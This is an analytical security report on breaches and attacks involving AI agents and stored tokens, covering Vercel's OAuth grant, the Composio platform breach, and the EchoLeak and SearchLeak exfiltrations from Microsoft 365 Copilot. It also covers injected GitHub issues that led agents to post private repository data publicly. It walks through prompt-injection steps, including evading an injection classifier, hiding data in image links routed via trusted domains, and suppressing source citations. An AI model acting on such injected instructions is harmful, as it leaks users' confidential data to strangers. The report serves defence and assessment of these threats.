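Google Workspace administrators can classify an outside app as trusted, limited or blocked. The setting that mattered for Vercel was the one for apps that nobody has classified yet. A setup guide by Harshawat describes two strict options. The company can block all such apps or let employees use them only for signing in, which shares basic details such as a name and an email address. Secureframe, which makes compliance software, tells its customers to choose the sign-in option because this keeps Google sign-in working on harmless sites.

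Either option would have stopped the employee from giving Context.ai wide access on their own. Google's *Review & manage third-party app access requests* describes how an employee can then request the app, and an administrator can allow it, dismiss the request or block the app. An administrator at Vercel might still have approved Context.ai, but they would have had good reasons to refuse a new consumer product from a small company that wanted broad access to a work account.

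The default setting is unclear. The same Google page describes unclassified apps as blocked by default, while Harshawat writes that, by default, users can grant any app access. Administrators should check their own settings.

Nudge Security's *AI isn't your breach risk. Your OAuth sprawl is* (2026) argues that blocking doesn't work because employees find a way around it. Nudge cites research by the consultancy Gartner in which 69% of employees admitted to bypassing security controls. If a company blocks the Google connection, Nudge says, the employee will sign up with an email address and password or use an API key. The alternative Nudge sells is to discover the apps employees use and talk to employees as they are about to click "Allow".

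Employees surely use this workaround, but it matters less than Nudge suggests. If the Vercel employee had signed up for the Office Suite with a separate password, Context.ai would have had only the files the employee uploaded, and no Google token to steal. An API key with broad access would be a worse workaround, since it could be as useful to a thief as a token.

A more serious limit is that each approval requirement covers only one system. Push Security and Nudge both note that a company can restrict app connections to Google and Microsoft while employees can still connect apps to its other services, such as Salesforce or GitHub, which have their own consent rules. Some of those services don't let an administrator restrict or remove such connections. Approval also doesn't protect a company from a break-in at a vendor its administrator has approved, such as the one that affected Drift's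 customers.

The number of grants also adds to the workload. Nudge says the average employee at its customers has made 88 grants to outside apps, 31 of which allow access to company data. It doesn't describe its sample, and a calculation later in the same post uses 18 data-access grants instead of 31, so these figures are rough at best. Push Security finds an average of 17 different AI apps per organisation connected to Microsoft and Google accounts, but it doesn't describe its sample either.

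The work of approving apps depends more on the number of different apps than on the number of grants, because an administrator can decide about each app once for everybody. One administrator could review seventeen AI apps in a few days. The total for all apps must be higher, but it should still be far below Nudge's figure of 88,000 grants for a company of 1,000 people. Approving new apps doesn't deal with grants that employees made earlier, so someone has to find those through periodic checks.

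### When the attacker asks for consent directly

The Vercel employee approved access for a legitimate product, and the theft came later. In consent phishing, attackers trick a person into approving their access directly, without going through a vendor, as the EvilTokens criminals did with device codes. Push Security says the 2025 phone campaign against Salesforce customers also began with device codes.

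Much standard security training doesn't prepare people for these attacks, because there is no fake sign-in page to spot. The messages may also be getting better. According to Trend Micro, Microsoft reported in April 2026 that attackers were using generative AI to write personalised lures for device-code phishing.

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, showed in October 2025 how an attacker could use an AI agent as bait, a technique it called "CoPhish". The attacker builds a chat agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making such agents, and shares the agent's demonstration page, which has a Microsoft web address. The page has a login button, which the attacker sets to open a consent screen for a malicious app. If the visitor accepts, the agent sends the resulting token to the attacker. The agent helps the attacker mainly because people trust a page hosted by Microsoft.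 The technique doesn't involve tricking a language model.

Administrator approval helps against CoPhish because it stops employees from approving a malicious app themselves. Microsoft's stricter defaults do the same for permissions to access files and mail. However, an administrator who falls for the trick can still consent for the whole organisation. Approval is less reliable against device-code attacks, because an attacker can start the device sign-in with an app that the organisation already trusts, leaving no new app to approve. To prevent this, the organisation has to restrict device sign-in.

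### Is this an AI problem?

Nudge Security calls AI a red herring in the Vercel case and says that any free productivity app in Context.ai's place would have led to the same breach. A close precedent that didn't involve an AI product supports this view. Trend Micro compares the case to the 2023 breach of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. Malware on an employee's device stole a login session, and the attacker used it to get into internal systems and take customers' secrets.

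Arcade (2026), which sells software for running agents, agrees that the attack was ordinary. The attacker didn't use prompt injection or exploit a flaw in the Model Context Protocol. But Arcade thinks AI agents make this kind of theft more damaging, because developers can't predict what users will ask an agent to do and so request more scopes than they would for a single-purpose app.

This is plausible, but Arcade offers no measurements, and it sells narrower tokens as the solution. Nudge has a commercial interest on the other side, since it sells an inventory of every kind of app.

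Nudge's substitution works only if the replacement app has equally broad access. If the employee had connected a free scheduling app that could only read the calendar, a thief with that token would have learned when the employee had meetings, but it's hard to see how they would have got from there to customers' database passwords. The dispute therefore depends on whether AI tools request broader access than other apps. The Vercel case can't settle that because Context.ai hasn't published its scopes, but someone could settle it by comparing the scopes that a large sample of each requests.

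Jaime Blasco, Nudge's chief technology officer, was more moderate than his company's post. "None of this required a novel AI attack technique," he said in comments that The Hacker News published, but he added that agents make matters worse because young companies hold many customers' grants with very broad scopes. A vendor doesn't have to make AI products to lose its customers' secrets, as CircleCI shows, but the rush to try new AI tools probably puts more tokens in the hands of companies that have had little time to build their security.

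It makes more sense for companies to restrict apps by what they can access than by whether they use AI. A ban on unapproved AI tools would have stopped the Context.ai grant, but an employee could still let a mail-sorting app that doesn't use AI read every message in their inbox.

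## Composio, 2026: a company that stored tokens for other companies' agents

Context.ai stored tokens for users of its own product. Many companies that build agents prefer to outsource that job, because every outside service has its own consent procedure, scopes and rules for refreshing tokens. An integration platform does it for them and sells ready-made connectors.

Composio is an integration platform for AI agents. Suppose a startup sells a coding agent, and a user wants to connect her GitHub account. She clicks a button in the startup's product and approves access on GitHub's consent screen. GitHub then issues the tokens to Composio, and the startup gets a reference number for the connection. When the agent needs to open an issue on GitHub, the startup's software sends Composio the request and the number. Composio looks up the token, refreshes it if necessary, and sends the request to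 GitHub with the token attached. According to *Agent credentials at scale* (Choubey, 2026), an article on Composio's blog, the service covers more than 1,000 apps.

According to Composio's *General FAQs*, users connect through Composio's own OAuth credentials by default, though a developer can register a separate OAuth application. Composio also accepts API keys and passwords that users paste in. Composio's *Packaged proof* reports more than a million connected accounts.

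A thief who breaks into an integration platform may be able to reach the users of every agent maker that relies on it. Composio's design isn't unusual. Auth0, which makes login software, describes a similar central store in *Connected Accounts for Token Vault*. The risk is also older than AI agents. GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) describes an attacker who stole tokens that GitHub had issued to Heroku and Travis CI, two services for running and testing software. The attacker listed the organisations those tokens could reach, picked out interesting accounts and copied some of their private code.

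### From a monitoring agent to the tool sandbox

Composio disclosed its breach on 21 May 2026. Composio (2026) describes the attacker's route only in general terms. The attacker tried many exploits, which Composio believes a language model had generated, until one gave them access to an internal agentic tool. Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report failing connectors. The attacker used it to get into the more privileged automated systems that repair connectors. They then registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox, the isolated environment where Composio runs tool calls, and eventually ran their own code there.

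Composio hasn't explained how the attacker abused the monitoring tool. The attacker may have fed hostile instructions to the tool's language model or exploited a conventional software flaw. Either way, the attacker used a tool meant to watch and report to reach systems that could make changes. If the tool had only been able to file a report for an engineer, the attacker would have needed another way into the repair systems. But Composio would presumably have fixed broken connectors more slowly, which is a real drawback with a thousand apps to support.

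It is also unclear how the attacker got from the sandbox to the stored tokens. *Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026) says that, as of September, Composio's system encrypted tokens in storage and decrypted each one in the execution environment for the length of a call. If the May system worked similarly, the attacker was running code where tokens are decrypted, and encrypting them in storage would have done little to protect them.

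Accounts differ on the first step. Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, writes that the attack began with a stolen token for a Composio employee's Gmail account. The attacker, in his version, used it to read "magic links" (one-time sign-in links that some services email to users instead of asking for a password) and signed in to the monitoring tool with one. Composio also reports that the attacker compromised employees' Gmail tokens and used magic links to get into "auxiliary systems", but it describes this separately from the main route and doesn't say that the monitoring tool was one of those systems. It adds that the attacker did this from its staging system (normally a test copy of a product), so the attacker could have found the Gmail tokens after breaking in. Kapoor's version may still be right, but he was writing for Material Security, which sells monitoring of Google Workspace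 connections, and his version suits the company's product.

### 5,001 GitHub connections and 5,241 keys

Composio listed 5,001 leaked connections for GitHub, 12 for Gmail and 29 across two dozen other services. Of those 29, 19 were Composio's own test accounts. Composio says the total was about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies it held roughly 1.7 million.

The 0.3% covers only the leaks Composio had identified. Composio said the impact beyond them was unknown, and it was still investigating at the last update listed in its bulletin, on 27 May. It hasn't said what share of its GitHub connections leaked or what the attacker did with the tokens. The risk from each token depends on its scopes, which Kapoor notes can include permission to read and change private code.

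One of the GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code. Composio then obfuscated the code to make it harder for the attacker to find further weaknesses, and took its dashboard offline while it obfuscated the login systems' code.

The attacker probably also had access to a temporary cache containing 5,241 Composio API keys. A developer's software uses its key to identify itself to Composio, so a thief with the key could pose as the developer and have Composio act on users' accounts. Before the breach, a thief might also have been able to use the key to retrieve users' access tokens if the developer had turned off a setting that hides them. Composio now withholds the tokens regardless of that setting.

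Kapoor writes that the attacker copied all 5,241 keys, but later in the same article he calls them only potentially compromised. He adds them to the GitHub tokens to get the "10,242 doors" in his subtitle. The sum isn't very informative, because it combines confirmed leaks with keys the attacker may never have read. He also counts each key as one door, although a single key could give access to many users' accounts.

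### What customers heard, and when

Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May. It published its first notice that morning and revoked all its users' GitHub tokens, including those it had no reason to think had leaked. On 23 May it warned that its own API keys might have leaked too, and then recommended that customers ask their users to revoke every connected account. By the next morning it had revoked OAuth tokens for about 100 apps.

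Users received these warnings second-hand. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) describes the breach from the position of one Composio customer, an AI agent service. Late on 21 May, Composio told Hyperagent that the breach had affected a few GitHub tokens belonging to Hyperagent's users, and Hyperagent notified those users the next day. On 23 May, Hyperagent found other unusual activity involving its Composio account and switched off every integration through Composio. By then, the possible exposure was thought to have begun at 06:00 UTC on 21 May, about two hours before the period Composio had given for GitHub. Hyperagent advised users to treat all the credentials they had connected through Composio as exposed, though it had no confirmation that anyone had misused them.

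According to *Composio Tool Deprecation* by Hatz AI, another customer, Composio initially indicated that the breach hadn't affected Hatz, then recommended late on 23 May that everyone replace their keys and reset their connections. Composio probably didn't know the scope of the breach when it gave the first assurance. A customer told two days into an investigation that it is unaffected would be wise to revoke its tokens anyway, because asking users to reconnect does much less harm than leaving a stolen token active.

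### Why deleting a connection may not cancel its token

A token works until the service that issued it stops accepting it. If a user disconnects her Gmail account in an agent's settings, the agent maker and Composio may both delete their copies of the token, but a thief can still use a stolen copy to open her mail. Google doesn't check whether Composio still has a copy, so someone has to get Google to invalidate the token. Hyperagent warned its users about this, because the disconnect button on its integrations page only removes the credential from Hyperagent.

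Composio's *Changelog* (2026) announced a revocation command on 12 May, nine days before the attack. The command asks the provider to invalidate a connection's tokens and reports which ones it revoked. Composio told developers to revoke the tokens before deleting the connection. The order matters because deletion removes the credentials from Composio, and the command works only on active connections. A developer who deletes first may therefore have to rely on the user to revoke access at Google or GitHub.

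Composio later added an option to revoke access at the same time as deleting a connection. Composio's *Delete a connected account* shows that the option is off by default and warns that revocation is irreversible. O'Leary confirms that it was still off by default in September, four months after the breach. It should be on by default, because people who click "disconnect" almost certainly expect the access to end. Composio may want to protect developers who delete a connection by accident, but the user can fix that mistake by giving consent again. Other platforms revoke access by default. Meld's *Deleting connections* says that deleting a connection in its bank-linking service also deletes it at the underlying provider, although a customer with duplicate connections has to delete all of them to cut the link.

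Revocation can also be incomplete. Some providers let Composio revoke only one of a connection's two tokens, and some don't let it revoke either. Revoking only the access token achieves little if a thief can still use the refresh token to get a new one. Developers therefore have to read the revocation command's report, since the command can run without revoking both tokens.

Composio says it couldn't revoke some connections, fewer than 5% of the total. One reason is that Google refuses revocation requests for apps that a Workspace administrator has approved for the organisation. The token remains valid, and the administrator has to remove the app in the Workspace console. Administrator approval might have prevented the Vercel breach, but here it meant that neither Composio nor the agent maker could cancel the access on the customer's behalf. Google also refuses if the developer has deleted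 or disabled the OAuth application, which a developer might well do to cut off access.

Composio doesn't say whether the 5% is a share of all connections or only of those that use OAuth. If it is a share of all connections, the upper limit is about 84,000, far more than the number known to have leaked.

API keys are harder to deal with. Composio could delete its own keys, and on the night of 23 May it began deleting every key created before 11 p.m. the previous day. Customers' software stopped working unless they had already installed new keys. Composio also used its logs to restrict each customer's keys to the internet addresses that customer had used in the two weeks before the breach, which locked out customers whose addresses had changed. Companies using Drift had to work out such restrictions themselves.

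Composio mostly couldn't cancel the keys that users had pasted in for other services, just as Salesloft couldn't cancel the keys of Drift's customers. It did revoke keys at six companies, including Vercel and Cloudflare, and it asked more than 50 others, such as OpenAI and Notion, to find and cancel exposed credentials themselves. For most of the rest, users had to sign in to each service, delete the old key and create a new one. Hyperagent told its users to do this even for Vercel, about two and a half hours after Composio said it had revoked Vercel keys. Checking at Vercel was the safer advice, because Vercel's own list shows whether a key still exists.

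Even when every credential can be cancelled, a company still has to find them all. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, detected an attack on 11 May 2026 and quickly replaced many GitHub tokens but missed one, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026). It had wrongly concluded that one of its automated workflows was unaffected, and the attackers used the remaining token to steal Grafana's source code. LiteLLM, whose software routes requests to language models, had a similar problem. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used a leaked master key that was still active to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious release.

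### The case for central storage

The breach shows the risk of storing so many tokens in one place, but they have to be stored somewhere, and many of the alternatives are worse protected. Choubey writes that developers who manage credentials themselves tend to leave them in settings files or unencrypted databases, from where they can get into logs or the text a model reads. His argument draws on his employer's sales case, but independent evidence supports part of it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro, an application-security company, searched 104,185 settings files that users of the coding agent Claude Code had accidentally made public, and found 2,539 working or sensitive secrets, including database passwords and cloud keys. The agent had saved them as part of commands that developers had allowed it to run without asking.

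Apiiro has its own products to sell, and many of these secrets were passwords typed into commands, which an integration platform wouldn't have held. The files also leaked one developer at a time. Scattered storage probably leads to more leaks, while central storage makes a single leak much larger. Nobody has published figures showing which exposes more secrets in total.

The best argument for central storage is that Composio alone revoked tokens for about 100 apps within roughly three days. If every agent maker had kept its own tokens and a flaw in shared software had exposed them, each would have had to revoke them separately, and some would surely have been slow. Choubey also points out that an agent maker can cut off a connection at Composio without changing or redeploying its software, which he says can take hours. This comparison is a little unfair, because the owner of a leaked key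 can usually cancel it at the provider immediately, wherever it is stored, and needs to redeploy only to get the agent working again.

A platform can also keep tokens away from the language model. O'Leary says that neither the model nor the customer's application now receives a token, so hostile instructions in an email can't make the agent reveal one, though they can still make it misuse its access. Auth0's store protects tokens less, because the application fetches the token and calls the outside service itself.

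### Customer-held keys and other alternatives

According to O'Leary, Composio has since switched to storing only hashes of its own API keys. Composio can use a hash to check a key but not to recover it, so a thief who copied the hashes couldn't sign in with them. Hashing doesn't work for users' OAuth tokens, because Composio has to send the real token to Google or GitHub.

Composio lets customers control the keys that encrypt those tokens. The customer runs a small proxy program in its own cloud account and keeps the keys there. Composio stores the encrypted tokens and manages the connections, but only the proxy can decrypt a token and attach it to a request. An attacker who copied Composio's whole database could not use the tokens without the customer's keys.

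Many products that advertise customer-managed keys offer less than this. Zep, which stores data for AI agents, explains in *Bring Your Own Key (BYOK)* that the customer owns the key but gives Zep the right to use it. The customer can cut off Zep's future access, but an attacker who controls the vendor's running software could use the key as the vendor does, at least until the customer notices. Such an arrangement might not have stopped someone who was running code inside Composio's sandbox.

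Even with the proxy, Composio still manages the connections, so an attacker inside Composio could perhaps send the proxy requests that look legitimate and use it to act on users' accounts without seeing a token. O'Leary writes that if a customer revokes its master key, "every credential goes dead immediately". This is true of the encrypted copies, but a token already stolen in readable form stays valid until the provider revokes it. Composio also sets up the proxy individually for each customer, so small agent makers may not get it.

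A customer can instead run the whole platform in its own cloud account. Choubey says this option is available only on Composio's Enterprise tier. A break-in at one customer then doesn't expose the others, but each customer has to secure its own copy, and a small company may do that worse than Composio.

Some customers left. Hyperagent began building its own integrations for Google's and GitHub's services, which means it stores its users' tokens itself. Hatz AI moved users to MCP servers run by the services themselves, such as Linear and Salesforce. This removes one company from the chain and is probably the best option where it exists. But Hatz had no official replacement for its Gmail and Google Calendar connections, so it suggested connecting through Zapier or Make, which are integration platforms like Composio.

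A company can also use a platform for only some of its connections. Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, used Composio for integrations in its Slack agent and workflow features but handled GitHub and GitLab in-house. Its customers' code repositories were therefore never exposed through Composio, where GitHub made up over 99% of the connections known to have leaked. Mintlify still had to replace the credentials it had entrusted to Composio.

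## EchoLeak, 2025: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

In the Drift, Vercel and Composio breaches, the attackers stole credentials from companies that stood between users and their accounts. Microsoft makes Microsoft 365 Copilot and also hosts the mail, files, calendars and chats it searches, so Copilot doesn't need a company in between. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found that a stranger could still get data out of Copilot by emailing an employee. The attacker didn't need a password, a token or an account at the employee's company.

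Aim Labs discovered the flaw, named it EchoLeak and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack from published material, without reproducing it. According to that paper's timeline, Microsoft began fixing the flaw in April 2025 and finished in May, before the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

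Nobody has reported an attack that used EchoLeak. Microsoft said there had been no exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and it told Aim Labs that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check this, but Microsoft was well placed to look for attacks because it ran all the services the stolen data would have passed through.

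### How the email got in and the data got out

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software searches her mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the language model's input along with her question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the model answer questions about company matters that weren't in its training data. It also means a stranger's email can end up in the same input as a confidential document.

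The attack had five stages, and Microsoft had a defence in place at several of them:

1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions. Microsoft used a classifier to catch text that tries to give Copilot orders, but the researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee. The email never mentioned Copilot or AI.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieves the email as relevant. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote one long email with sections on many topics that staff ask about.
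3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its input and writes it into a web address as part of its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
4. The web address is for an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it as soon as the answer appears. The request contains the full address, including the stolen text.
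5. The browser should have blocked the request, because Copilot's page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load images. But the list included Microsoft Teams, which had a service that fetched outside content for link previews. The researchers addressed the image request to Teams, and Teams passed it on to their server.

The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source. The employee would have seen at most a broken image, with nothing to connect it to the stranger's email.

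The researchers found weaker versions of the attack first. The first version required the employee to click a link. Another sent the request through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared files and internal sites, but the employee had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The researchers kept searching the allowed sites until they found one that required neither step.

The final version is usually called "zero-click". The employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, but she does have to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. SC Media reports that in Aim Security's video, the victim asks about a subject the email mentions. Ravia says that Copilot retrieved the long email for questions on various topics, but he doesn't give a success rate.

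Her question also limited what the attacker could get. According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's input, such as the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved. If she asked about the leave policy, the attacker might have got nothing of value, but a question about a planned acquisition could have exposed a lot. The attacker could send more emails and wait, but couldn't choose the question.

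Only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection "causing" concrete data theft in a production AI system. The technique wasn't new. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and another case of his lethal trifecta. Ravia makes a narrower and more convincing claim, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious page or could take only very restricted data, and that EchoLeak had neither limit.

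### What "LLM scope violation" means

Ravia calls the central step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent.

Suppose the employee has received the attacker's email and also has access to a confidential project plan. She is allowed to read both, so Copilot, which acts for her, is too. Every permission check correctly passes. But the attacker has no right to see the plan, and no check covers the combination of the two documents, so the attacker's email can determine what Copilot does with the plan.

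EchoLeak is another case of the confused-deputy problem, and Ravia says it breaks the principle of least privilege. That is true if the principle applies to the email, which should have no power over internal documents. But Copilot's permissions alone would not have looked excessive under that principle, because an assistant that answers questions about mail and projects has to read both.

"Scope violation" describes what went wrong more precisely than "prompt injection", but would be hard to turn into a rule. If an employee asks Copilot whether a supplier's quotation fits her department's budget, the supplier's email should affect which budget figures Copilot looks up. Software would have to distinguish information in an email from instructions, and the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it read like ordinary office instructions. Ravia also has a commercial reason to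 promote a new category, since Aim Labs developed a product to detect scope violations.

### Which of the proposed defences would have worked

Reddy and Gujral propose many defences and include a table of which ones should block which stage of the attack. They mention "our tests" once, but they say elsewhere that they ran no experiments, and they label the table theoretical, so it is best read as informed opinion.

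Several of their proposals are meant to stop the injection. A developer can mark outside text with special tags and tell the model not to obey anything inside them. Filters can look for known attack phrases, a second model can inspect the input, and the main model can be trained on examples of attacks. Microsoft (2025) calls its version of tagging Spotlighting. It puts markers around untrusted text or between its words, or encodes the text so that it looks different from the user's request.

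Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't rule it out. EchoLeak had already bypassed one of them, the classifier. When these defences fail, they don't limit what Copilot can read or where the data can go. Microsoft says it designs its systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

Other proposals limit what the model can read at one time. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources by trustworthiness and having Copilot answer from internal sources by default, adding outside email only when the user asks for it. They write that if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, "EchoLeak fails by design". Yet their table lists this defence as failing against zero-click theft. The text is more persuasive than the table, provided that ordinary software enforces the separation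 before the model receives anything, because the malicious instructions would then never reach the model.

This defense addresses the scope violation most directly, but it makes the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. A finance team asking about its own reports might not need outside mail. But a salesperson who wants Copilot to compare a customer's email with the company's price list would have to let it use both together, which would make the attack possible again.

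The remaining proposals aim to stop data from leaving. Copilot could remove all images and unapproved links from its answers before showing them. For EchoLeak, removing images would have been an easy and effective fix, since answers about mail and documents rarely need images from other sites. It would have stopped the automatic request even after a successful injection, though an attacker could still have tried to make the employee click a link.

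The table also lists a strict content security policy as a control that stops the automatic request. But Microsoft already had such a policy, and the request went out through a site on the approved list. An approved list works only if no site on it will fetch an arbitrary outside address on request. Reddy and Gujral also recommend securing the services that do this, and without that step the rest of the policy would have made little difference to EchoLeak.

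They also suggest asking the user before Copilot contacts an outside site. In their example, the question names the attacker's website. But in EchoLeak the browser's request went to Teams, so a simple version of the question would have asked the employee to approve a Microsoft address, and she would surely have agreed. Approval works better when the user can see what she is sending. In Microsoft's example, Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, but the user has to read it and press send herself.

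### SearchLeak, June 2026

A year later, the data-security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot. *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search, which covers a company's mail, meetings and files. This time the victim had to click a link.

The link led to a genuine Microsoft page, so tools that check for suspicious websites had no reason to block it. The link also contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions as soon as the page opened. The instructions were to find an email and put its title into the address of an image.

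Copilot had a safeguard that turned any code in an answer into harmless text, but applied it only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the list of approved image sources. Bing's search-by-image feature then requested the image from the attacker's server, which recorded the stolen title.

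A stolen email title can be harmful because services often put sign-in codes in titles. An attacker could try to log in to one of the victim's other accounts, wait for the service to email a code, and use SearchLeak to read it. Varonis says the same attack could have exposed salaries, acquisition plans and anything else the victim could find through Copilot. This is plausible given what Copilot can search, but Varonis's published example steals only an email title.

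Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 4 June, says that Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw, nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to act. It rates the flaw critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10, compared with the 9.3 Aim Security gave EchoLeak. The score is lower partly because exploiting the flaw requires a click. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had published an advisory with the same title for a separate Copilot flaw.

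The main difference from EchoLeak was how the instructions arrived. They came in as the user's own search query, so the request looked like an employee asking Copilot to search her own mail. Tagging outside text or excluding outside email therefore wouldn't have helped. The attacker also no longer had to wait for the user to ask a useful question, because the link contained one.

Both attacks got data out in almost the same way, by hiding it in an image address and sending it through a Microsoft service that the browser trusted. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Ravia published in 2025. The month after that disclosure, Microsoft wrote that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for variants. Either it didn't check every approved site for the weakness it had found in Teams, or it checked and missed Bing. Varonis now advises companies to review such lists for any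 site that will fetch an address a user supplies, which would have been equally good advice a year earlier.

### Copilot respects permissions, but the permissions are often too broad

Microsoft typically reassures users that Copilot works on their behalf and can access only what they have permission to access. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that Microsoft repeated this in guidance updated on 18 August 2026, two months after SearchLeak.

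The statement is accurate, and the limit it describes also restricts attackers. If an employee can't open the payroll folder, an attacker who misdirects her Copilot can't reach it either. But the statement addresses only what the employee herself might see, and EchoLeak and SearchLeak let a stranger use her access. Varonis says the attacker effectively inherits everything the victim can read, without signing in.

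An employee can have access to a great many company files. In its deployment guidance, Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for organisations introducing Copilot. Microsoft's *What's New in Security & Compliance for SharePoint* lists ordinary causes such as sites set to public and files shared with everyone in the company by default. Employees also save important documents in shared folders without checking who else can open them. Copilot can search all of these files for the employee, or for an attacker who has misdirected it.

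The available figures on excess access come from companies that sell ways to reduce it. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) analyses 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, who used 4% of their permissions and accessed 9% of the sensitive data over 90 days. Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, concludes that workers have ten times the access they need. But use over a few months isn't a good measure of need, since an accountant may need tax files that they open only once a year. Even if workers need three or four times as much access as Oso estimates, most of the access they have would be unnecessary.

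Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) uses data from a selection of the data-security company's own customers in the first half of 2025. It finds that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation on average, and it counts a little over 3,000 user interactions with Copilot per organisation. If the two figures cover the same activity, Copilot accessed roughly a thousand sensitive records per interaction, so "accessed" probably includes many records that no user ever saw. The first figure is a better measure of how widely Copilot searches than of how much it reveals.

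Companies can reduce the exposure in two ways. The first is to correct the permissions. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* tells administrators not to assume that existing permissions are right, and warns that an attacker who takes over one account can use Copilot to search every document the account can reach. Removing unnecessary access helps against that attacker and both leaks.

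The second is to give Copilot less access than its user has. Microsoft lets administrators stop Copilot from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels, even if the employee can open those files. Ravia says that, to his knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak, and labels wouldn't have stopped the injection. They could have kept the most sensitive files out of the answer, but only if somebody had applied them. Microsoft lists unlabelled files among the common causes of oversharing.

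Neither measure does much to protect the employee's own mailbox. She needs access to her mail, and Copilot needs the same access to help her with it. The email title in the SearchLeak example came from a mailbox like hers, and correcting every permission in SharePoint would not have protected it.

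## Tickets, code issues and calendar invitations as routes into private data

Email is one of several ways strangers can get text in front of a company's agent. Open-source projects let anyone report a bug, support portals take requests from customers, and many calendars show invitations from people the owner has never met. These systems need to accept text from outsiders to do their job. Before agents, a hostile message in one of them could do little unless it fooled the person reading it. An agent that reads the message can be misdirected by it, and may also have access to private code, internal tickets or the user's mail.

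EchoLeak exploited the same weakness through email, but Copilot could only answer questions, so the researchers had to send the data out in an image address. The agents described here could also post comments, edit tickets or open web pages, which made it easier for an attacker to extract data.

### Public issues that reach private code

GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private, and one account often has both. Anyone with a GitHub account can normally post an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository, or submit a "pull request", which proposes a change to the code.

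Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a developer who has connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to GitHub's official MCP server. Researchers at the AI security company set up a test account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pacman game. They posted an issue containing hidden instructions in the public repository, then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the test user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

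The agent could read the private repositories because the server works through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. The agent didn't need that access to look at bug reports for a public game. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but according to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs' report doesn't include a response from GitHub. According to the report, GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching the server, because the server's code had no flaw and only carried out valid requests. Maple wrote in *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub* that there were no known active attacks of this kind at the time.

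In 2026 GitHub launched Agentic Workflows, which start an agent when something happens in a repository, without an employee having to ask a question first. Levi's *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma in July 2026, shows that these workflows can leak private data too. Noma's test workflow started when an issue was assigned. It could read the issue, comment on it, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

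The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After GitHub's automation assigned it, the agent fetched the README files (project introductions) from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi got around them by adding one ordinary word to the instructions. A README is rarely a company's most sensitive file, but the agent's read access wasn't limited to harmless files.

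Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the workflow's configuration, while Levi calls it a vulnerability in GitHub's product. Both views have merit, because whoever sets up a workflow to answer public issues shouldn't let it read every private repository, and GitHub's safeguards were supposed to catch this mistake but didn't.

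Four months earlier, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had also described this type of leak, saying that a misdirected agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub ran the agent in an isolated container behind a firewall, which makes it harder to send data to an outside server, but that didn't help here because the workflow allowed the agent to post comments.

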